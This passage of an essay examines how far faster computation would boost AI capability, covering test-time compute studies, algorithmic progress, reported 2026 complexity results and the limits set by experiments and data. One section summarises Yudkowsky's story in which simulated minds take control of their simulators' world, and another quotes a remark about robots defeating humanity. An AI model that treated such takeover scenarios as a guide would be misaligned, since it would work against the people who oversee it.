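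Behaviour over a limited range of situations can't show whether a system is intelligent, because a large enough table can copy any program over a finite set of inputs. The table fails outside that range. Block's table for an hour-long conversation has no entry for the sixty-first minute, while a person who had followed the conversation could carry on.

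## How much existing systems gain from more computation and better algorithms

Trying every program is the crudest way to use a fast computer. Another way is to give more computing steps to programs that already play chess or answer questions. These programs tend to do better with more steps, and researchers have measured by how much.

A chess program that looks eight half-moves ahead, with thirty legal moves in every position, has 30⁸ or about 656 billion lines to examine. A machine twice as fast finishes in half the time and plays the same move. If it uses the full time instead, it can look further ahead, which may change the move. A programmer can also reduce the work with alpha-beta pruning, a method from the 1950s that stops examining a move once it finds a reply that makes the move worse than one already available. If the program happens to try the best moves first, it needs to examine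 only about 1.6 million lines and still makes an equally good choice. Speed alone allows a quicker answer or a deeper search, but it doesn't supply the pruning.

Pruning saves computing steps, so it would be unnecessary with unlimited speed. A better algorithm would still help if it used less memory or data, or found answers that the old one never would.

### Chess and Hex

Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player rated *d* points above an opponent is expected to score 10^(*d*/400) times as much as the opponent in games between them. With a 400-point lead, the expected score is ten times the opponent's.

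In 2016 the computer-chess tester Andreas Strangmüller matched the program Komodo 9.3 against itself, giving one side twice as much time. Doubling the time from 10 to 20 seconds a game, plus a small allowance per move, gave an advantage of 144 rating points. Further doublings gave 133, 112, 101, 93, 73, 59 and finally 51 points, with the last going from about 21 minutes to 43. Draws also became more common, because a program that already plays very well makes few mistakes that a faster copy can exploit. Nobody knows how much stronger a program could get before it reached perfect play.

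In Hex, two players each try to connect two opposite sides of a board of hexagons. Perfect play is known for small boards, so researchers can measure a program's improvement all the way up to it. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Andy Jones (2021) trained neural networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. With very little computation, the networks played almost at random. Their ratings then rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in computation, and levelled off at perfect play. While ratings were still rising, a player with twice as much computation as its opponent won about two thirds of the games. Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by about seven.

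Jones also found that ten times more computation in training let a player reach the same strength with about fifteen times less search per move, until there was no search left to remove. A fast machine can therefore make up for much of a network's weak training by searching more.

In less tidy subjects, extra computation while answering is a limited substitute for training. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) gave a small language model extra computation on mathematics questions and compared it with a model fourteen times larger. The small model could do better on questions it already sometimes answered correctly. On the hardest questions, extra computation did little, and the larger model's training helped more.

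### Many attempts and a checker

The simplest way to use more computation on a language model is to ask it the same question many times. The attempts differ because the model chooses its words partly at random. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. For a problem with a 1% success rate, this reaches 63% after 100 attempts and 99% after about 460.

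Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured the effect of repeated attempts across whole sets of problems. One model fixed 15.9% of a set of real software bugs with one attempt at each, and 56% with 250 attempts at each. The share of a set solved rises much more gradually than the chance of solving a single problem, because the problems differ so much in difficulty. In the first ten attempts the model solves most of the problems it gets right half the time, and in the next few hundred it solves most of those it gets right once in a hundred. When the number of attempts is plotted on a logarithmic axis, the share solved often rises in nearly a straight line over a wide range. It flattens once the only problems left are those the model never solves.

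Software tests identified the successful bug fixes. When Brown and colleagues gave a small model competition mathematics questions without such a checker, the share with at least one correct attempt rose from about 83% after 100 attempts to 98% after 10,000. They tried several ways of choosing which attempt to submit, including voting and having a second model score the answers. The best method got about 40.5% of the questions right with 100 attempts and only 41.4% with 10,000.

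Taking a majority vote among a model's repeated answers makes the model more consistent, which helps only if it is usually right. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, a majority of 101 votes is correct about 98% of the time. If the model is correct only 40% of the time, the majority is correct about 2% of the time, so the extra computation makes the model less accurate.

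A checker that sometimes makes mistakes also limits how much extra attempts can help. Suppose one attempt in a thousand is correct, and a test accepts every correct attempt but also 1% of wrong ones. Among a million attempts, 1,000 correct ones and 9,990 wrong ones pass, so an accepted answer has about a 9% chance of being right. Making a trillion attempts would not change that figure. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found this effect in programming tasks with incomplete tests, where weaker models could not match stronger ones however many attempts they made.

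A proof checker has no such ceiling, which is one reason why AI has made so much progress in mathematics in 2026.

### Longer reasoning

A model can also use its steps for one long attempt, in which each part builds on what came before. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *s1* with a program that deleted the ending whenever a model tried to finish its reasoning and inserted the word "Wait". The model often then rechecked its work and corrected a mistake. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 50% to 57%, then levelled off after about six interruptions, partly because the model began to repeat itself. The competition had only thirty questions, so the gain amounted to two more correct answers.

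More reasoning can also lower accuracy. Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed tasks on which several models did worse the longer they reasoned. In one task, models had to say how many fruits someone with an apple and an orange has, given an irrelevant probability about the fruits' varieties. They typically answered two after short reasoning, but were more likely to work the probability into the answer after longer reasoning. In another task, models had to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. With short reasoning they relied mostly on hours of study, but with longer reasoning they gave more weight to sleep and stress, which mattered less in the data. Giving the models a few worked examples largely corrected this.

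These were problems with particular models and prompts, and better training may remove them. A designer can also keep the early answer and discard the later one, but this again requires a checker to tell which is better.

By late 2026 an AI model could spend weeks on a single attempt at a problem. Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* reports that OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck said a model had worked on one theorem from the time of the company's October release until OpenAI published the proof on 24 November. If that took seven weeks, a machine a thousand times faster would have needed about 70 minutes, assuming the model never had to wait for anything.

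### Elo, odds and failure rates

How impressive such gains look depends largely on the scale used to measure them. Suppose each doubling of computation adds 100 Elo points against an opponent whose strength stays the same.

| Doublings | Computation | Rating lead | Odds | Points won | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 4 | 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% | 24% |
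| 4 | 16 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% | 9% |
| 8 | 256 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% | 1% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The rating rises in a straight line when plotted against the number of doublings, while the odds grow exponentially. The share of points won barely rises after eight doublings, which makes progress look nearly stopped, although the share lost keeps falling tenfold with every four doublings. The rating follows a flattening logarithmic curve when plotted against the computation itself, because each additional 100 points takes as much computation as all the earlier ones together.

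Ord's point that a tiny gain in reliability can mean far fewer failures applies here. If a job has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, raising reliability from 99% to 99.9% per step raises the chance of success from 37% to 90%. The longest job the system would finish at least half the time grows from 68 steps to 692.

An early test of a reasoning model can also be read in two ways. In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 on Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles at two settings, one using about 172 times as much computation as the other. The score rose from 75.7% to 87.5%. That is only twelve percentage points, but it cut the failures roughly in half. If each further halving also took 172 times as much computation, getting down to 1% failures would take another 140 million times as much. Two results are too few to extrapolate from, but they show how much computation the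 last few per cent can take. With unlimited speed that amount wouldn't matter, and the only question would be whether the score would keep rising or level off.

### More efficient training

Better algorithms have often improved performance as much as far faster machines would have. In 1997 IBM needed a special supercomputer, Deep Blue, to beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. *Measuring Hardware Overhang* (Hippke, 2020) estimated that a modern version of the chess program Stockfish would play at that level on an ordinary desktop computer from 1994.

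Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) analysed language model results published between 2012 and 2023. They estimated that the computation needed to train a model to predict text with a given accuracy had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, took this to imply a 22,000-fold total gain and tried to identify its sources. They trained small models with and without the period's main innovations and found that these innovations explained a factor of less than ten. Other innovations described in the literature explained a further factor of less than ten.

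Most of the rest came from the switch from an older recurrent design to the transformer, whose advantage increases with the size of the training run. If an advantage doubles whenever a run gets ten times larger, a design that is twice as efficient at 10¹⁷ operations is 128 times as efficient at 10²³. Counting such effects, Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a factor of 6,930. At small scale, progress had been far slower than the usual estimates suggest. Much of the 22,000-fold gain appeared only as hardware grew, so the full gain was not available on the computers of 2012.

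Researchers outside the companies can only guess at more recent gains. In late 2026, the blogger Zvi reported in *AI #196* that OpenAI had published how its pretraining perplexity had improved over time. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better. OpenAI asked other companies to publish the same data and suggested using the figure to pace development.

Unlimited speed would remove the need for algorithms that save computing steps, but it would not supply more training data. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied almost exactly this case in *Pre-training Under Infinite Compute*. They fixed the training text at 200 million tokens and tested how good a model could become with unlimited computation. The usual approach, training larger models with more passes through the text, eventually failed because the models began to memorise it. The researchers then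 penalised large parameter values about thirty times more heavily than usual and combined the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimated that, with ever more computation, this method would perform as well as their baseline method with 5.17 times as much text.

This is one of the few direct measurements of how far computation can substitute for data. A factor of five is useful, and better methods may well improve on it, but the curve levelled off at a finite value. The method also needs more memory because it uses several copies of a large model. Kim and colleagues compressed the group into a single model an eighth of its size, which kept 83% of the benefit of combining them.

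### The end of the exponential time hypothesis

Researchers use both theory and experiment to study how much an algorithm can be improved. In the autumn of 2026, AI models answered several long-standing questions of this kind.

The best-known version concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions can all hold at once when each mentions at most three yes-or-no variables. For a party, one condition might be that Ann comes, or Bob comes, or Carol stays away. With *n* guests there are 2ⁿ possible guest lists, or about 10³⁰ for 100 guests. Before 2026 the best methods needed about 1.307ⁿ steps, or about 400 billion for 100 guests. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that such improvements have a limit. Their exponential time hypothesis states that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least *c*ⁿ steps in the worst case, for some fixed *c* greater than 1.

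On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a disproof, in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false*, and *A 2^o(n) time algorithm for 3-SAT*. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the new running time as 2 to the power of

constant × *n* × (log log *n*) / √(log *n*)

The fraction after *n* eventually shrinks towards zero, so the number of steps falls below *c*ⁿ for every *c* above 1. But it shrinks extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, the fraction is 0.97 for a million variables, 0.66 for 2¹⁰⁰ variables and 0.13 for 2^10,000.

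Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, describes how the algorithm turns a 3-SAT formula into a network of linked tables and merges them in groups, level by level. Each additional level squares the number of tables needed and multiplies the exponent of the running time by about 1/√2. Halving the exponent therefore takes two levels and raises the number of tables to the fourth power. Cutting it to a thousandth takes twenty levels and raises the number of tables to roughly the millionth power.

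The new method therefore overtakes older ones only on formulas too large to write down. Majdoddin improved it, and for a favourable kind of formula it now overtakes them at about 2⁴²⁰, or 10¹²⁶, conditions, while the observable universe contains around 10⁸⁰ atoms. For 3-SAT in general, the estimated crossover is at 2^(8.6 billion) variables. Majdoddin also proved that no algorithm with the same grid-like structure can overtake the older methods on general formulas with fewer than about 2^6,000 variables.

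A machine with unlimited speed would gain nothing from this. OpenAI's version needs only a polynomial amount of memory, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, but trying every guest list takes barely more memory than storing the conditions.

The theoretical consequences are also smaller than they first seemed. Hundreds of papers had assumed the hypothesis to show that other problems were hard. Brunner and colleagues show that many of these results hold almost unchanged under an older and weaker conjecture, which rules out only running times such as 2 to the power of *n*^0.99. The faster method does extend to some problems, such as vertex cover, which asks for the smallest set of points that touches every line in a network. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) points out that the speed-up doesn't obviously carry over when the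 chosen points must also be connected to each other.

In The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, Impagliazzo expected "no immediate consequences for almost all people". Ryan Williams, who had long doubted the hypothesis, thought the result opened the way to much more efficient computing in many areas. Majdoddin's figures support Impagliazzo's view for now, though a different method might have a far lower crossover.

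### Matrix multiplication and the Fourier transform

Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The textbook method for multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes *n*³ multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applied repeatedly to blocks within larger matrices, his method takes about *n*^2.81 multiplications. Later methods lowered the exponent to 2.371177, according to *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026).

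In October 2026 OpenAI proved that the exponent for matrix multiplication could come arbitrarily close to 9/4, or 2.25. The first proof gave no usable procedure, and *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of that month's results, notes that it offers "no competitive finite matrix size". *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* then supplied an explicit algorithm, and *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) gave a version that works in every number system with the four operations of arithmetic.

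On 24 November OpenAI's *The matrix multiplication exponent is nine fourths* proved that no exact method can have an exponent below 2.25. According to Kasanmascheff, the proof shows that a method with a smaller exponent could be used to compress many networks that check lists for duplicates into one that is smaller than any such network can be. The lower bound on duplicate checking from an earlier section was a step in this proof. Fakti.bg reports that OpenAI did not mention the bound's importance and that outside researchers spotted it while reading the paper. Kasanmascheff also mentions a September preprint by the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun that claims an exponent of 2, which can't be right if 2.25 is the minimum.

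An exponent describes how the number of steps grows with *n*, but it doesn't determine the number of steps at a given size. A method that takes 1,000,000 × *n*^2.25 steps is slower than one that takes *n*³ until *n* reaches 100 million. Programmers therefore still use the textbook method or Strassen's to multiply matrices. IT之家's *OpenAI 再度抛出重要数学成果* (2026) notes that memory access and hardware design also matter in practice.

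According to OpenAI's paper, multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes at least *n*^2.25/2 multiplications and divisions for every *n* from 2 upwards, so the bound is informative even at ordinary sizes. For 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, the textbook method uses 1.07 billion multiplications, Strassen's uses 282 million, and any exact method needs at least about 3 million multiplications and divisions. No future algorithm, whether written by people or AI, can therefore reduce Strassen's count by more than a factor of about 95. After that, exact matrix multiplication can get faster only with faster or more parallel hardware.

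The other November result concerns the discrete Fourier transform, which breaks a signal such as a sound recording into its frequencies. The standard fast method takes about *n* log *n* steps for *n* samples. In September OpenAI reduced the power of the logarithm slightly below 1, and others then competed to lower it further. Yao and Liu (2026) reached *n*(log *n*)^0.99698 in *A Numerical Refinement of an Exact Discrete Fourier Transform Bound*. For a million samples, that would save less than 1% of the steps, even ignoring the very large constant factor in their construction.

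The November paper was a much bigger advance. According to Kasanmascheff, it brought the power of the logarithm arbitrarily close to one half, and proved that exact circuits of the usual kind need at least a constant times *n*√(log *n*) operations. For a million samples, log *n* is about 20, so, ignoring constants, such circuits can improve on the 1960s method by a factor of at most √20, or about 4.5.

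Such limits apply to exact matrix multiplication. They don't prevent an AI system from saving computation by rounding its numbers, skipping parts of a calculation that hardly affect the result, or using a design that multiplies fewer matrices.

### Complexity as an objection to powerful AI

Some writers infer from such results that AI will never greatly surpass people. The technologist Ramez Naam argued that the difficulty of most interesting problems grows much faster than their size, and that designing a mind is probably one of these problems. If the difficulty grows as the square of the target intelligence, a system twice as capable as its designers could build one only about 1.4 times as capable as those designers, or about 70% as capable as itself. The inventor Nathan Myhrvold similarly expected hard problems to leave machines unable to do a growing range of work.

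In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern considers each step of the argument that computational complexity limits AI doubtful or false. According to the argument, most tasks that require intelligence belong to hard classes such as NP, and hard problems are solvable only when they are small. The best agent would therefore solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals, and the slightly larger rewards would make little difference in the long run.

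The reply about worst cases is the most convincing. A problem counts as hard if some of its instances are hard, and the ones people care about may not be. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, is a standard example of a hard problem, yet programs have found the shortest route through 85,900 places. By 2007 they had also found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible, which is close enough for a delivery company.

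Gwern also points out that agents can change a problem instead of solving it. For example, a warehouse robot with poor vision works well once someone puts barcodes on the floor. Myhrvold's own examples of what machines did well were chess and Go, which are hard in the same sense that was supposed to protect other work from machines.

Gwern also replies that a widely believed conjecture might turn out to be false in a helpful direction. The exponential time hypothesis has since turned out to be false in this way, but it made no practical difference. Gwern's reply about constant factors is better, since two machines that face the same growth rate can differ in speed by a factor of a million. But on an exponential problem with no shortcut, a machine that is a million times faster can handle only twenty more items. Such problems would limit a superintelligence, as they limit any real machine.

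The objection fails because it assumes those problems are typical of the ones intelligence is used to solve. Humans can't solve large, hard instances of them either, yet they still differ enormously in what they achieve. Gwern quotes Aaronson's remark that robots could defeat humanity without solving every NP problem quickly, as long as they had better rules of thumb than ours. With unlimited speed, the objection wouldn't apply to any problem that fits in memory, because exponentially many steps would take no longer than a few.

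*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a later essay by Naam from November 2026, compares forecasts with internal figures from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. Between June and October, the length of the real tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied. Naam blames this partly on benchmarks, which favour tasks that a machine can mark as right or wrong over the messier work that people do. If so, the shortfall would come from the lack of a checker, the same problem that made 10,000 attempts at a mathematics question hardly better than 100, and would have nothing to do with NP.

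## What a fast thinker has to wait for

A computer can check a mathematical proof by itself, but testing most scientific claims requires an observation or an experiment. A faster computer doesn't make either happen sooner.

### Hypotheses that fit the same data

Suppose a sealed machine has printed 1, 2 and 4. It may be doubling each number, which would make the next one 8, or adding 1, then 2, then 3, which would make it 7. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, data change the odds between two hypotheses only if the data were more likely under one than under the other. Both rules made these data certain, so someone who started at even odds stays at even odds, whether they think for a second or a thousand years, until they see the fourth number, which would settle the question.

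A thinker can still prefer one rule because it is simpler, as AIXI does. But that preference doesn't come from anything the machine printed.

Computation helps when two hypotheses make different predictions about data that people already have, and nobody has worked those predictions out. By 1859 astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit drifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Einstein calculated that general relativity gives the right drift. A faster thinker might have done this decades earlier with no new observations. Nobody knows how much of today's data could be explained in the same way, by thought alone, and much of the dispute about fast thinkers depends on the answer.

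### Three frames of a falling apple

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued the optimistic side in his short story *That Alien Message* (2008). On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit per second. After about four million bits, enough for one picture, the flickering stops for ten years. By the fifth picture, people understand the physics of the senders' world well enough to predict most of what they will see. They conclude that their own universe is a simulation on the senders' computer. They eventually get access to the senders' internet and take control. Their preparation takes half a billion years, which is three days for the senders, a speed-up of about 60 billion.

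Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though it might still rank Newton's theory higher. He accepts that one bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability, but this limit is very loose. Twenty bits could in principle single out one hypothesis in a million, and a compressed webcam picture contains hundreds of thousands of bits.

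The argument assumes a search through every computable hypothesis, weighted by simplicity, as in Solomonoff's method. It also assumes that the true laws are simple enough to rank highly and that they affect the pixels detectably.

A computational physicist disputed that last assumption in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). Webcam video of a falling apple fits a constant downward pull, Newton's theory of gravity and Einstein's equally well. In Newton's theory, the pull grows slightly as the apple nears the Earth's centre. Over a one-metre fall, the apple would move about 50 nanometres further than under a constant pull, but one pixel of the video might cover a millimetre. The predictions of Newton's and Einstein's theories differ by far less than 50 nanometres.

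Two apples falling side by side even seem to count against Newton, because they don't visibly attract each other. The essay estimates that two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would move by the width of a hydrogen atom in ten seconds. The correct distance is about ten times larger, but a slight draught would still move the apples much more. When Henry Cavendish measured such a force in 1798, he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind, and no webcam would record an experiment like that by accident.

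The essay's pictures of an apple and some grass turn out to be computer graphics, made with no law of gravity in the code. A reader who had deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about how they were made.

One commenter replied that real apples and grass depend on chemistry, and that a thinker could work out which simple laws allow chemistry and life. Few laws might qualify, and relativity might be among them. Unlimited speed makes this approach more plausible, but the machine would also need enough memory to simulate a world that contains apples.

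The two sides are partly arguing about different claims. Yudkowsky says that general relativity would be on the list of hypotheses, while the physicist denies that anyone could deduce it from the pictures, and both can be right. A machine with unlimited speed could write out every short theory of physics before it saw anything, and it would then know which observations to ask for, but it would still have to get them. Even the people in Yudkowsky's story read the senders' physics papers and have the senders' laboratories make proteins for them.

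### Kelly's objection to "thinkism"

In *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly mocks the idea that enough intelligence can solve problems by thought alone. He expects little to happen on the day after a smarter-than-human AI appears. He says no intelligence could work out how cells age just by reading and thinking about the existing literature, because the answer isn't in it. Someone has to do the experiments, which can't go faster than the cells grow. He adds that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. In another post, *The Thinkism Fallacy*, he says people who credit success to intelligence forget about data, experience and creativity.

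Kelly assumes that existing data are not enough and that the missing experiments are numerous and slow. He gives little argument for either assumption. Both are plausible for ageing, but not for every problem in biology. In one of the scenarios he ridicules, an AI solves protein folding, the problem of predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, within hours. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, has since become very good at predicting the shapes of natural proteins, and its creators shared a Nobel Prize in 2024. But AlphaFold could work quickly because it had learned from more than 100,000 structures that laboratories had already measured over about five decades.

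### Weather forecasts

Even with good equations and plenty of data, small measurement errors can limit what a fast thinker can predict. The atmosphere is chaotic, so errors in a forecaster's starting data grow. Assume for simplicity that they double every two days, however fast the forecaster computes. A thousand is about 2¹⁰, so measurements a thousand times finer allow about ten more doublings before the errors reach the same size, which adds about 20 days to the forecast. Measurements a million times finer add about 40 days.

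*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) calculates how far ahead a forecast can reach by dividing the information available at the start by the rate at which it is lost. In its example, the forecast loses half a bit per day, so a thousandfold improvement, which adds ten bits, extends it by 20 days. Sotala makes the more general point that predicting further ahead often takes exponentially more measurements, but adds that humans aren't necessarily close to the limit already.

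The real atmosphere may be harder to predict, because small errors seem to grow faster than large ones. Suppose the first halving of the error adds two days to the forecast, the next adds one day, the next half a day, and so on. Perfect measurements would then add only four days in total. *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019) shows that the forecast range is strictly finite if the growth rate rises quickly enough as errors shrink, and cites estimates of 7 to 14 days for the atmosphere.

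In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) used the AI weather model GraphCast to search for better starting data for forecasts made throughout 2020. Small corrections to the data cut the error at ten days by 86%, and some skill lasted beyond 30 days. But they found the corrections by comparing each forecast with the weather that followed, which a real forecaster can't do in advance. When they put the same corrections into a different model, the error fell by at most 21%, so many of the corrections were probably compensating for GraphCast's own faults. GraphCast can forecast a month ahead with some skill if it has the right starting data, but whether anyone can find those data in time is an open question.

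In the other result, more computing steps went with worse forecasts. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, compared four versions of an AI model called Pangu-Weather. The version that advances the weather 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version that advances it one hour at a time takes 24 times as many steps and was useful for only 2 days. They attribute this to what each version learned. A model trained on coarse data learns the average effect of small, fast disturbances on large weather systems, but not how quickly errors in those disturbances grow.

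Hassanzadeh and colleagues also recall an old estimate that forecasting the weather from past data alone would need about 10³⁰ years of records. Models trained on about 40 years of records now match or beat the best physics-based forecasts on many measures. Estimates of how much data a task needs can be very wrong, usually because they are based on a particular method.

### The part of research that can't be hurried

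Amdahl's law applies to research as well as to processors. Suppose a ten-year project consists of nine years of thinking and one year of experiments that nobody can speed up. A team that thinks a thousand times faster finishes in a year and about three days. An infinitely fast team still takes a year, so the speed-up can't exceed tenfold. If experiments took up half of the original project, the limit would be twofold.

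The most influential recent discussion of such limits is by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), borrows an idea from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it runs out of planes, more pilots don't help. He asks what intelligence runs short of in the same way, and suggests five factors:

- the speed of the outside world, including cells, animals, hardware and people
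- data, which particle physicists lack even though they have plenty of theories
- intrinsic complexity, as in chaotic systems
- constraints from humans, such as laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials
- physical laws, such as the speed of light

Amodei guesses that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten years. He is very sceptical that it could fit 100 years into one, but is open to 1,000 years in five to ten. Both views follow from what he calls an "unavoidable constant delay". Suppose any major advance takes five experiments, each lasting a year and depending on the one before. The first advance would take at least five years, however intelligent the AI, but a large enough effort could produce many advances in the fifth year.

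### Luuk's model of experimental testing

Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, has tried to put a number on the limit. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, imagines a researcher who chooses one hypothesis at a time and tests it. Every test takes the same time, however clever the researcher is. With probability β the researcher picks the best hypothesis available, and otherwise picks at random. If a fraction *r* of the hypotheses are productive, the chance that a test succeeds is

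β + (1 − β) × *r*

Suppose an ordinary researcher has a β of 0.1, a superintelligent one has a β of 0.9, and one hypothesis in ten is productive. The ordinary researcher succeeds in 19% of tests and the superintelligent one in 91%, so the superintelligent researcher progresses 4.8 times as fast. If only one hypothesis in a hundred is productive, the ratio rises to 8.3. It cannot exceed 0.9/0.1 = 9, however hard the problem is.

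Luuk then ran simulations with 100 real hypotheses, some of which the researcher could test only after confirming others, and up to nine useless hypotheses for each real one. The superintelligent researcher finished 1.8 to 8.9 times as fast as the ordinary one, and its advantage was smallest when there were no useless hypotheses. Each test took 1 unit of time in one scenario and 100 in another. A researcher who always chose perfectly needed 9.4 units in the first and 902 in the second.

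Thinking takes no time in this model, so every researcher in it already has unlimited speed. More speed would help only by raising β. The ceiling of nine follows directly from the assumption that ordinary researchers make the best choice a tenth of the time, so it is less informative than it looks. If they make the best choice about once in a hundred tries, the ceiling is 100, and the simulated advantage reached 55. Nobody has measured β for real scientists. The model also leaves out experiments that test many hypotheses at once and, as Luuk acknowledges, reasoning that produces knowledge without a test.

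### Fewer and faster experiments

Choosing experiments well can greatly shorten the wait for results. Suppose there are 1,000 possible explanations for a disease, exactly one is right, and each experiment takes a month. Testing them one at a time takes about 500 months on average, or more than 40 years. If each experiment can instead rule out half of the remaining explanations, ten are enough, since 2¹⁰ is slightly more than 1,000. It may even be possible to run all ten at once and finish in a month, if the explanations are numbered in binary and each experiment reveals a different digit of the right one's number.

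Designing such experiments mostly takes computation, so unlimited speed would help. But there may be no practical experiment that separates the explanations so neatly, and the right explanation may not be on the list. When a surprising result suggests an explanation nobody had considered, the next experiment has to wait for that result. This is why Luuk thinks parallel testing can increase the amount of research done without removing the wait.

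Simulation can replace some experiments. Kelly points out that someone has to test a simulation against the real thing, at the real thing's pace, but a simulation that has passed its tests can answer many further questions at computer speed. Unlimited speed would be especially valuable in chemistry, where physicists already know the relevant equations but can solve them accurately only for small molecules. The obvious method needs memory that grows exponentially with the number of particles. Another method adds up the contributions of all possible histories one at a time, which takes very little memory but an enormous number of steps, so a machine with unlimited speed could use it. The machine could then predict how a drug binds to a protein, but not how a particular patient will react, because nobody has measured the state of every cell in the patient's body.

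Better instruments are Amodei's main reason for optimism. He attributes more than half of the progress in biology to perhaps one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things. He thinks more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. His best example is CRISPR, a method of editing genes. Biologists had known about the bacterial system behind it since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes in general. That delay came largely from a missing idea, which fast thinkers might have supplied.

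### Slow sensors and slow machinery

A machine that thinks very fast also has trouble seeing and moving. Sandberg observes that to fast sensors "the world is dim and noisy". Suppose a million photons per second reach a light sensor. At a thousand readings per second, each reading collects about a thousand photons, with random variation of around 3%. At a million readings per second, each collects one photon on average, and more than a third collect none. The machine has to wait for more light before it can tell what it is looking at. Acting sooner means acting on less information, so Sandberg suggests that the amount of acceptable uncertainty may be the real limit on how fast the machine can decide.

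Machinery is slower still. If a robot arm takes a tenth of a second to respond, a processor running at 3 billion steps per second completes 300 million steps while it waits. Making the processor a thousand times faster raises that to 300 billion steps, but the arm takes just as long to respond. Small machines usually respond sooner than large ones, so a fast mind would get more use out of tiny, nearby tools than a crane.

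Speed clearly helps with control tasks such as steering. A helmsman who reacts too late keeps oversteering, and the boat swings from side to side. Sandberg notes that such systems can become stable once the controller reacts quickly enough. A fast machine can therefore keep a drone level by measuring and correcting its tilt many times a second, up to the speed of its sensors and motors, so it doesn't need to predict a gust of wind weeks ahead.

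### Mathematics, physics and medicine

Finding a proof and checking it are both computation, so mathematicians don't have to wait for anything outside the calculation. OpenAI's work on its Navier–Stokes proof, including the computer-checked version, took more than four days. It would have taken about six minutes on computers a thousand times faster.

Physicists proposed the Higgs boson in 1964 and detected it in 2012, after building a collider 27 kilometres around. Thinking faster might have shortened the design work, but not the time needed to dig the tunnel. The Navier–Stokes proof involves infinite speeds, which real water can't reach. The equations must therefore stop describing water at some point before that, and finding out where requires measurements of real fluids.

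In medicine, the wait is longest when a treatment's effect is slow or small. Luuk gives typical times of days to weeks for making a candidate drug, weeks to months for toxicity tests, years for clinical trials and decades for long-term observation. Some of these times could shrink. Amodei points out that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug with ten times the effect needs about a hundredth as many. Regulators cleared the first mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 within about nine months, and Amodei thinks two would have been enough. Tests of treatments that slow ageing are harder to speed up. He expects AI to make a doubled human lifespan possible within a decade, but notes that people might not know it had worked until much later.

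Many fields lie between mathematics and medicine in how long they have to wait for results. Programmers can run most tests immediately, but a fault that appears once a month in ordinary use may take months to show up unless many people are using the program. AI experiments also run on computers, but they can still take weeks. Ord argues that the time each round of improvement takes limits how explosive the growth can become.

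## Speed gains that feed further speed gains

Designing a faster computer takes research, and a capable enough AI system could do that research itself. A modest gain in speed might then lead to a larger one, and so on, until the machine came close to unlimited speed. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion.

### Two years, one year, six months

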